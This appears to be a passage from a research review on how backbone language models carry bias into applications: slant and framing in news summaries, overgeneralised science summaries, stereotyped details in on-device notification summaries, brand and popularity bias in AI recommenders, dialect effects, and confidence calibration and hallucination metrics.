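Of the three browsers, Edge scored highest for accuracy but also softened slant and anger most often. It was the only one to reduce slant significantly more often in right-leaning articles than in left-leaning ones. All three toned down articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them (53% against 24% in Edge, 40% against 24% in Chrome and 31% against 20% in Comet), though the researchers think this may simply reflect how the articles expressed those views.

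Labelling errors probably account for some of the measured softening. GPT-5.2's slant labels matched human ones 80% of the time, and an article wrongly labelled as slanted will often get a summary correctly labelled as neutral. These errors can't easily explain the differences between browsers, since all three summarized the same articles.

Whether softening is a distortion depends on what the summary is for. A reader who wants the bare facts of a court case may not want the columnist's outrage. But Xia and colleagues point out that emphasis and emotional tone often show readers how important or urgent an event is, and a calm summary of an alarming report loses that information.

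Their audit describes whole products, as the EBU's does. Edge's summaries may differ from Chrome's because of the model, the instructions Microsoft gives it, or both. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to give several models the same texts and request.

### Framing across 27 systems

*Frame In, Frame Out*, the benchmark that the donkey-meat example came from, offers a partial answer. Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, ranging from small models such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude. The dataset calls for one-sentence summaries, so a system has to decide what matters most. Signs of framing included evaluative words, blame, and emphasis on one aspect of the story over others.

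Three OpenAI models voted on each summary. To check them, an expert in framing labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the jury and the experts was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the jury voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When it voted "not framed", the experts nevertheless considered the summary framed 16.3% of the time. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, depending on the vote. If the jury calls a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, the system's corrected framing rate is

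FR = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p) = 0.163 + 0.615p.

The correction shrinks the differences between systems. No system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, and a gap of 10 percentage points in the jury's votes becomes a gap of about 6. The true gap may well be larger than that. A vote of "framed" is probably more reliable for a system that frames most of its summaries than for one that rarely does. The formula uses the same two numbers for both, so it pulls every system towards the average.

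Even on this compressed scale, large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama had higher framing rates than the small ones, and often higher rates than the human-written summaries. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate of about 53% for political news, and many of the larger models exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science.

Size itself may not be the cause. Within a family of models, the larger versions framed slightly less than the smaller ones (correlation −0.44). Small models may also score low because their garbled sentences can hardly convey an interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that training matters more, and models fine-tuned on the BBC summaries did have framing rates 8 to 19 points lower than their base versions (95% confidence interval).

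The benchmark compares the models' summaries with human ones, not with the articles, so it can't show whether a system invented a frame or passed on the journalist's. Its systems, all from before 2025, also differ in architecture, size and fine-tuning at once, and they come from two earlier collections that cover different articles. The benchmark is good evidence that summarizers differ in how much they frame, but weaker evidence about what any current backbone model would contribute.

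### Changes of tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize the same 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed.

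They also tested whether summaries favoured the opening of a text. They divided each original into thirds and used a separate model to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| Backbone | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
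|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The most common change in summaries of reviews was from positive to neutral. Phi-3 made this change in 21% of summaries and the other models in 6% to 7%, so a shop that used Phi-3 to condense its reviews would make popular products look less popular. For interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. Changes from positive to negative, or from negative to positive, were rare.

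The choice of backbone made a difference of 20 points on reviews but only about 4 on interviews. A builder who compared these models only on interviews would have found little difference between them and would not have discovered how Phi-3 handles reviews.

The preference for openings is weaker evidence of distortion, because people often put their main point first and a good summary of such a text should resemble its opening. The preference does harm when a reviewer starts with praise and ends with the reason for returning the product. Alessa and colleagues found it in every model, at rates between 4.0% and 7.6%, so changing the underlying model would do little to reduce it. The tone figures depend on a single automatic labeller, and if it mislabels either the source or the summary, the mistake can be counted as a change in tone. All four models are old, and most are small.

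### Which political views survive

A summary of several articles can also drop a whole point of view. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), Huang, Maab and Yamagishi gave 13 open models the same simple prompt and sets of articles about the same news event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. One test used equal numbers of articles from each side, so they considered a summary fair if it was one-third left, one-third centre and one-third right. A small classifier trained to recognize political leaning scored the summaries. The table shows the results for five of the models.

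| Backbone | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 6% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

The centre's share was between 4% and 22% for all 13 models. Huang and colleagues conclude that models under-represent centrist views and over-represent partisan ones. Kennedy and colleagues found almost the reverse, with summaries from nine models shifted towards the centre. The browser audit also found that summaries softened partisan articles.

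The results may conflict partly because the tasks differ. A model that combines articles from opposing sides has to report their arguments, and a classifier may label a summary partisan if it gives the Republican case and then the Democratic one, even though many readers would call it balanced. The scoring also differs, since Huang and colleagues used a classifier that may seldom label a model's prose as centrist, whatever it contains, while Kennedy and colleagues used a different evaluator. Neither study reliably shows how far these summaries are from the centre.

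The differences between underlying models are more trustworthy, because each study used the same evaluator for every model. Under Huang and colleagues' classifier, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with Gemma 3 27B would raise the right's share from 39% to 66%. Moving from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 72-billion one would lower the left's share from 46% to 27%. A builder who upgrades to a larger model from the same provider therefore can't assume the balance of views will stay the same.

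Huang and colleagues also measured how many of the people, places and organizations named in the articles appeared in the summaries. Adding instructions to be fair reduced this coverage in all three model families, even when the prompts improved political balance. Reducing slant can therefore increase omission, which a builder who measures only slant would miss.

Models' summaries can differ without showing a political lean. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets. The researchers compared each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The models differed significantly, but Gemini's summaries were closer to the coverage on both sides, which the paper interprets as better summarizing.

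### Lost qualifications in science summaries

The conclusions of medical trials usually come with limits, such as the dose, length of treatment and kind of patient. One trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, turning the finding into a general claim about the drug.

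Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines 4,900 summaries by ten models for changes of this kind. It covers three ways a summary can broaden a finding: turning a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present ("lowered" becomes "lowers"), and turning a description into a recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with a broader conclusion than any in the abstract. For the right-hand column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

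| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so a model could introduce one in only 80 cases. Llama did so in 71 of those 80, or 89%, compared with 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested with and without that request except Claude, and nobody has established why.

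Expert writers showed this habit much less. The researchers compared 100 full-length medical articles with their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as in the expert summaries. The models might have looked better in a comparison with university press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate.

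This study gave different underlying models the same task, but it didn't control the conditions perfectly. The researchers used Llama through a programming interface, with its temperature (the randomness of its output) set to 0.7. They used ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek through the companies' own chat products, whose settings and instructions outsiders can't see.

Such settings can matter a great deal. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo on full articles, both directly and through ChatGPT. Its odds of a broad conclusion, converted from the study's regression, were about 2.8 times those of the original articles when used directly and between 4.5 and 9 times in three rounds with ChatGPT. The rounds vary too much for this to be firm evidence, but it suggests that a product can strengthen its underlying model's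 tendency to draw broad conclusions.

Peters and Chin-Yee's standard is strict. Many readers would hardly notice a change from "lowered" to "lowers", and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They worry about unquantified claims because a sentence such as "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2025), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues warn that such claims are especially likely to mislead when audiences interpret them differently. For a tool meant only to summarize, the original conclusion is a reasonable standard. Llama and Claude differ so widely on it that the choice of underlying model clearly matters.

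### Apple's summaries of messages and notifications

Most of these summaries go to people who asked for them, but Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, also summarizes incoming notifications, messages and emails without a request each time. It uses a language model of about three billion parameters that Apple (2025) compressed heavily to run on the device. The non-profit group AI Forensics tested this model in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026).

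In one experiment, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's stated ethnicity. They had the model summarize every version ten times. According to The Decoder's article *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white characters, 64% for Black characters, 86% for Hispanic characters and 89% for Asian characters. Each summary may be accurate on its own, but someone who reads many of them will see ethnicity mentioned more often when a person isn't white. The pattern is visible only when many summaries are compared.

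In other tests, the summaries invented details that weren't in the text. The researchers wrote more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of cases the summary tied the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Another 900 scenarios didn't specify which of two people a fact applied to. In one, a panellist was unfamiliar with the topic, and the text didn't say which of the two it was. The summary said it was the panellist of short stature.

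AI Forensics also ran these ambiguous social scenarios on a second model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is about a third of the size.

| Backbone | Summaries with an invented association | Share of inventions that match a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 15% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6% | 59% |

Multiplying the two columns gives stereotyped inventions in about 11% of the Apple model's summaries and 3.5% of Gemma's. Both models summarized the same scenarios, so the task alone can't explain the Apple model's higher rate. Small size can't explain it either, because Gemma is smaller and did better. Replacing Apple's model with Gemma removes nine of the 15 percentage points, so those nine come from the backbone. The other six could come from the wording of the scenarios or from a habit both models share, and a comparison of two models can't separate those. The comparison also can't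 show whether the Apple model's higher rate comes from its training data, its later tuning or its compression, although a developer who builds on the model gets all three.

The comparison covers only invented associations, so it leaves open whether Gemma would also mention some ethnicities more than others. AI Forensics tested Apple's model through the framework Apple offers to outside developers, not through the finished notification feature. The results are therefore directly relevant to anyone building an app on the model, but Apple's own notification summaries may use different instructions that weaken or strengthen the tendency. In the pass-through formula, the audit supplies the bare-model scores, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Getting the application scores, *H*₁ and *H*₂, would require running the same scenarios through the notification feature, once with each model.

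## Do recommenders favour what the model already knows?

A summarizer works from a text in its prompt, but a recommender often has to name things its prompt doesn't mention. A model asked for good running shoes can suggest only brands it learned about in training or finds by searching. This can lead to two biases. Popularity bias means recommending popular items more often than a user's tastes warrant. Familiarity bias means preferring an item the model recognizes to an unknown one with the same description. Both biases hurt a shoe company founded last month. Popularity bias also hurts a small shoemaker that has been in business for decades, but that shoemaker benefits from familiarity bias.

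### Three ways to build a recommender

The simplest way to build a recommender is to ask the model directly for suggestions. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave models a list of films a person had watched and asked for ten more. The suggestions come entirely from what the model learned in training, so it can't recommend a film it never encountered there.

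In a second design, a program that needs less computing power picks a short list from the catalogue, and the model ranks it. The model can't add a film of its own, but its memory still affects the order. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Filling the Gaps*, argue that models have learned far more about some items than others, including which other items the same people tend to buy, and rely too heavily on the ones they have learned most about. Adding a full description of every item to fill these gaps lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets they tried. They think models have trouble finding what matters in such long prompts. The order in which the candidates are listed can also affect the result, which rarely happens in traditional recommenders. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 200 studies,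 cite evidence that models favour items near the start of the list.

The third design fine-tunes the model on purchase or viewing histories. Each training example pairs a person's past choices with the item they chose next, and the model learns to write that item's title. The builder's data can now offset what the model learned in pretraining, although the model still uses that knowledge to interpret the titles.

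AI search tools combine the first two designs. The model can name a brand from memory, write the brand into a search query, or pick it from the pages the search returns.

### Popular brands in AI search

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested which of these happens. In October 2026 they put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions covered insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport, and none named a brand. One asked which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked each question with web search on and off, and with and without a description of the buyer, ten times in each condition. They tracked 1,176 brands across the resulting 19,200 answers, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

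With web search off, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100, compared with 0.89 more with web search on. These differences are small because most brands rarely appear. Brands in the least popular fifth appeared in under 1% of answers, and those in the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the engine. With search on, brands in the top fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand.

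The table shows the same measure for each engine, in extra mentions per 100 answers for a tenfold rise in popularity.

| Engine | Web search off | Web search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.34 | 0.43 |

If we treat the model with search off as the bare model and the model with search on as the application, a line through these three pairs gives a pass-through of about 0.92, so almost all the difference between the models seems to remain when search is added. But three points are very few, and each company also supplies its own search system, so the pairs differ in more than the underlying model. Gemini also searched the web in only 44% of the calls in which it could. When it did search, its figure was lower, at 0.95, but Gemini determined which questions led to a search, and those may have differed from the rest.

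The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Without search, Perplexity almost never named an insurer. With search, it named more of them, mostly well-known ones. Its figure for insurance rose from 0.06 to 0.97, while the one for sport fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Similar averages with and without search therefore don't prove that the brands came from memory in both cases.

GPT's search records give more direct evidence. GPT writes its first query before receiving any results, so when that query names a brand, the model's memory has influenced which pages it finds. Among the travel brands its answers mentioned, 7% of those in the least popular fifth were already in the first query, compared with 45% of those in the most popular fifth. For insurance brands, the figures were 1% and 8%.

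Other results are evidence against memory as the only source of the brands named. Answers based on similar search queries named similar brands, whereas a model relying only on memory should name much the same brands each time it answers a question, whatever it searches for. For GPT, query similarity was related almost as strongly to the brands named as to the sources retrieved (slopes of 3.57 and 4.10), and the relationship held when the researchers removed brand names from the queries before comparing them. Most of the brands mentioned also appeared in at least one retrieved page (95.5% of mentions for GPT, 97.3% for Perplexity and 60.9% for Gemini). The researchers couldn't check another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions because some pages were unreadable.

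Monaco and colleagues point out that a brand's presence on a page doesn't show that the model included the brand in its answer because of that page. A model that searches for a brand by name will find pages about it. The web also has more pages about popular brands, so search could replace a skew in the model's memory with a similar skew in the documents. That would explain why the totals hardly change, and a builder's application would still favour popular brands.

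The audit doesn't test whether the popular brands deserve their extra mentions. These brands may offer better products or be easier to buy. The researchers needed an experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from the effect of its merits.

### The same page under another name

Monaco and colleagues chose 24 of the questions and collected five real product pages for each. With web search off, they gave a model all five pages and asked it to rank them. They kept four pages the same throughout. On the fifth, they changed only the web address and the names of the brand, the product and its technologies. They tested the three models from the audit and DeepSeek V3.2, and varied the order of the pages.

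The page ranked 3.21 on average under its true brand (1 is best) and 3.65 under an invented brand, a drop of 0.44 positions. The table gives a breakdown of this result and the other comparisons.

| Version of the page | Compared with | Positions gained |
|---|---|---|
| True brand, true product name | Invented brand and product name | 0.44 |
| True brand, true product name | True brand, invented product name | 0.14 |
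| True brand, invented product name | Invented brand and product name | 0.30 |
| Less-known real brand, invented product name | Invented brand and product name | 0.19 |
| Better-known real brand, invented product name | Less-known real brand, invented product name | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text | Original text | 0.02 (not significant) |

The true brand helped in all four sectors and all four models, by between 0.24 positions in DeepSeek and 0.57 in GPT. Even a real brand that few people search for and that didn't make the product did better than an invented one.

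Greater popularity had no significant effect on a page's position. The better-known brand typically had more than 200 times as many Google searches as the less-known one, yet carrying its name raised a page by only 0.05 positions. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22, so a modest benefit is still possible. The result suggests that familiarity helps a brand once the model is comparing pages, while popularity may help earlier, by getting the brand into the model's queries and the pages it retrieves.

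Rewriting the page made almost no difference. Monaco and colleagues tried a clearer structure, smoother prose and a more authoritative tone, while keeping every fact. The margin of error rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 positions. A new company can't expect better writing alone to make up for an unknown name. They didn't test false claims or invented statistics, which might work better.

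Models could sometimes recognize a page even with its names removed. When asked to guess the brand, they were right 38% of the time, but the brand's advantage was no larger on pages that models recognized more often. An invented brand also differs somewhat from a new one, since a real start-up would have a working website and perhaps some reviews for a search tool to find. As with preferences among shops and publishers, some caution about an unknown seller may be reasonable.

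*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a much more extreme result. Its first experiment offered one real skincare brand and nine invented ones, all identical except for their names. A model with no preference would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but the real brand won all 670 valid trials. The preference may still have been slight, because even a slight preference can decide every trial when the products are identical and only one can win. Monaco and colleagues' pages described different products, which gave the models other reasons to choose.

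### Popularity bias before and after fine-tuning

Recommenders had popularity bias long before language models. Traditional ones learn from what many people have watched or bought, and those records contain more data on popular items. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested were less biased than traditional recommenders, even though popular items also dominate the text that language models learn from.

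They used MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings, and measured a film's popularity by how many ratings it had. The bias score for each user is

bias = (average log popularity of recommended films) − (average log popularity of films watched).

The logarithm keeps a few blockbusters from dominating the averages. A score of zero means the recommendations are about as popular as the films the person already watches, so recommending blockbusters to someone who likes blockbusters doesn't count as bias. A score of 0.39 means the recommended films typically have about 1.5 times as many ratings as the watched ones. The last column shows how often a list of ten recommendations included a film the researchers had held back from the user's history.

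| Recommender | Popularity bias | Found a held-back film |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular films | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Traditional, based on similar films | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| Traditional, based on similar users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |

The language models were also far less accurate, partly because the traditional recommenders could learn from everyone's ratings while each model was given only one person's history. A recommender can easily get a low bias score by recommending badly, and random picks scored −4.02.

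The popularity measure may also favour the language models. It counts a film's MovieLens ratings rather than the amount of text about it in a model's training data, so a model could overuse films its training data covers heavily without raising its score much. Lee and colleagues found that item popularity was an imperfect guide to how well a model ranks an item, though better than the three more elaborate measures they compared it with.

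MovieLens may also be an unusual test because models may have memorized parts of it. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested had memorized part of a smaller MovieLens collection, and that the amount memorized was related to how well a model recommended films. A builder with a private catalogue can't assume the same accuracy or level of bias.

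*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes that prompted models still have popularity bias. This is compatible with Lichtenberg and colleagues' results, in which every model scored above zero. Untuned models can be less biased towards popular items than traditional recommenders but still have some bias.

Fine-tuning seems to remove this advantage. Wang, Cui and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on users' histories strengthened popularity bias. Popular items are more often the correct answer in these histories, so training rewards the model for predicting them. In one of the studies, tuned models also over-recommended the genres most common in the training data.

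Similarly, most of the bias in Steed and colleagues' occupation classifier came from the fine-tuning data, and little came from the backbone. In a recommender fine-tuned on a shop's sales, popularity bias may therefore come mainly from the sales records, and a different backbone may not reduce it. The bias can also grow over time. If the recommender promotes popular products, people buy more of them, and those purchases become the next round of training data.

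### When a title's wording affects its chances

A traditional recommender usually identifies each item by a number in a database. A fine-tuned language model instead writes out the item's title one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the title's length and wording can affect whether the model recommends the item.

The usual score for an item is the probability that the model would write its whole title, which is the product of its token probabilities. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *LBR* that this favours short titles, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. The standard correction is to average over the tokens, but in their tests this favoured long titles instead.

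An invented example shows why. The application allows the model to write only titles in the catalogue, so after the first few words of a long title there may be just one way to continue. Suppose a short title has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. A long title starts with two equally uncertain tokens, followed by ten nearly forced ones with a probability of 0.95 each. The short title scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the long one 0.04 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.024, so the short title ranks higher, even though the model was equally uncertain about both where it had a real choice. With averaging, the short title gets 0.2 per token and the long one about 0.73, so the long title ranks higher because of ten tokens that carry almost no information about what the user wants.

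Length also matters in the user's history, where Li and colleagues found that items with longer titles received more of the model's attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. If someone once bought a kettle with a 30-word title, the model may give that kettle too much weight when it recommends other products.

Familiar wording can also make a model more likely to recommend a title. Lee and colleagues note that a model may give a title a high probability just because it contains common words, such as "New York", and not because the model has learned about the item.

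Fine-tuning can also make a model rely too much on the wording of its instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, masked different parts of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the user's history had about equal influence. Afterwards, the description had 4.69 times as much influence as the history in a dataset of toys and 6.58 times as much in one of clothing. The description is the same in every training example while the histories vary, so the model learns to associate the description's words with common titles.

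To see how this affected recommendations, the researchers replaced the user's history with "N/A" and ranked all the items by the probability the model still gave their titles. The top fifth of items in this ranking accounted for about 80% of the model's first-choice recommendations but only about 20% of the correct answers. Most users got items that matched the prompt's wording rather than their own tastes. Sellers could exploit this by writing titles that resemble the prompt.

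Most of these distortions come from the recommender's design. The length effects follow from the scoring rule and from using titles to represent items, so they should appear with any backbone used this way. The heavy reliance on the task description developed during fine-tuning. Swapping the backbone would probably change both only slightly, so a builder who blamed its provider would be mistaken. The advantage of familiar words comes from both the backbone and the design. Pretraining determines which words are probable, but this affects recommendations only because the design uses a title's probability to measure the user's interest. The same backbone might not favour familiar words if it were asked to pick from a numbered list.

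### Who seems to be asking

Recommendations also depend on what the prompt reveals about the user. According to *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), this information can come from a user-supplied system prompt, account data or earlier messages in the session, so it may affect the answer even when the question doesn't mention it.

In their audit, Monaco and colleagues placed three sentences about the buyer before some of the questions. One buyer was a parent of young children who had just taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible. Across the four sectors, descriptions of thrifty buyers like this one weakened the link between popularity and mentions from 0.98 to 0.80. Changing only the buyer's attitude to price gave 0.85, also significantly lower than with no description. Changing the buyer's family situation or experience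 instead gave 0.89, which was not significantly lower.

A likely reason is that the description narrows the request, which makes the best-known brands less obvious answers. The description also changed the searches. Outside insurance, 86% to 96% of calls with a thrifty buyer included at least one query with a word about price, compared with 25% to 46% of calls with no description. But the description's effect on the figure varied by model. For insurance, describing the buyer as willing to pay for quality raised GPT's figure from 0.91 to 1.59 and lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

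Users can also reveal something about themselves without meaning to. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe studies in which models inferred a person's gender from a name or viewing history and changed their recommendations. The way a question is written can have a similar effect. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick 20 restaurants from lists with equal numbers of Indian and American ones. They phrased 30 questions in Southern American English, in Indian English, and in a mixture of Hindi and English (code-switching), such as "Arre yaar, I'm dying of hunger." None of the dialects was meant to signal a preference for any cuisine.

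Compared with questions in American English, Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. For the 8B version, the increases were 2.5 and 2.1. Mistral Small 3.1 picked 3.1 more for Indian English. The larger of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant difference between dialects. The smaller one picked fewer Indian restaurants for mixed questions than for American English ones.

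The effect extended to products with no obvious connection to language. When the question mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products from a Walmart catalogue, and fewer beauty and personal care products.

Software and ChatGPT produced the dialect versions, and some differ in tone as well as dialect, so the exact sizes of the effects may not hold for real users. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model received the same questions and lists drawn in the same way. A restaurant finder has an inherited distortion, as defined here, if its suggestions change with the user's dialect when it runs on Llama but not when it runs on gpt-oss-120b. The users asked only for somewhere good to eat, although some might welcome the extra Indian restaurants.

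## Does the backbone's misplaced confidence reach the user?

An application can choose good sources, report them fairly and still mislead people by sounding too sure. Part of this overconfidence comes from the backbone model, because models differ widely in how readily they guess. But retrieved documents also affect a model's confidence, so a backbone that is well calibrated on its own can become overconfident inside a search tool.

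### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

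Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total.

Suppose a search tool answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, but only 42 of them (70%) are right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, and all of it comes from the higher-confidence answers.

A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. If the same tool attached 66% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, since 66 of the 100 answers are right, but users couldn't tell which ones to doubt. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, chance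 is 0.5, and the invented tool, with its original confidence scores, gets 0.55.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and claiming 50% confidence every time gives 0.25. The invented tool scores 0.246, only slightly better.

### Where a confidence score comes from

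A language model gives a probability to each token it might write next, so the probability of its answer is one sign of its confidence. Many builders can't use this sign because, as *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, people who reach a closed model through its provider's interface typically can't see such internal numbers. They can instead ask the model to state a percentage, or send the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

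Hedging words such as "probably" are easier to read than numbers, but readers disagree about how likely "probably" is. A refusal is the least precise signal, because it gives the user no answer to weigh.

These signals can give very different impressions of the same model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested a small Llama model on English questions without documents. One way of asking the model for its confidence as a percentage gave a Brier score of 0.445, while measuring agreement among 16 sampled answers gave 0.127 (lower is better). A builder who finds a model's stated percentages unreliable may still be able to get a usable confidence score from it another way.

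### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how models behave when they can't answer a factual question correctly. It contains thousands of questions in six fields and lets the model decline to answer. Among models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

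The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16. Its rate is 24/40, or 60%. A weaker model that gets 20 right, gives 24 wrong answers and declines 56 has a rate of 24/80, or 30%. The weaker model has the lower rate even though both give 24 wrong answers and the first is right more often when it answers, 71% of the time compared with 45%.

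A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A builder therefore needs to see both the rate and the accuracy.

Figures called "hallucination rates" may measure different things. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then soon changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model. Both measures show an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.4% on OpenAI's revised measure and 92% on Artificial Analysis's.

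That fall from 92% to 51% also shows that the tendency to guess can change a lot between one provider's releases. Training may explain why models guess at all. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourage models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question.

These rates describe what models do from memory. They don't show how the same models behave once an application gives them documents.

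### When the search finds nothing useful

Zhou and colleagues gave a Llama model English questions and a Qwen model Chinese ones, along with different mixtures of helpful and unhelpful passages. Helpful passages contained the answer, while unhelpful ones lacked it but resembled the question closely enough for a search system to return them. The table shows Brier scores, with confidence measured as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree.

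| Passages supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One helpful passage greatly improved calibration, even among 19 unhelpful ones. When every passage was unhelpful, the models became strongly overconfident. They even did worse on questions they could reliably answer from memory.

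The harm from unhelpful passages depends on the confidence signal, though. When the models stated their confidence as percentages, their Brier scores were lower (better) with ten unhelpful passages than with none, under all four prompts and in both languages. But the scores leave out refusals, which became much more common, so the rows don't cover the same questions.

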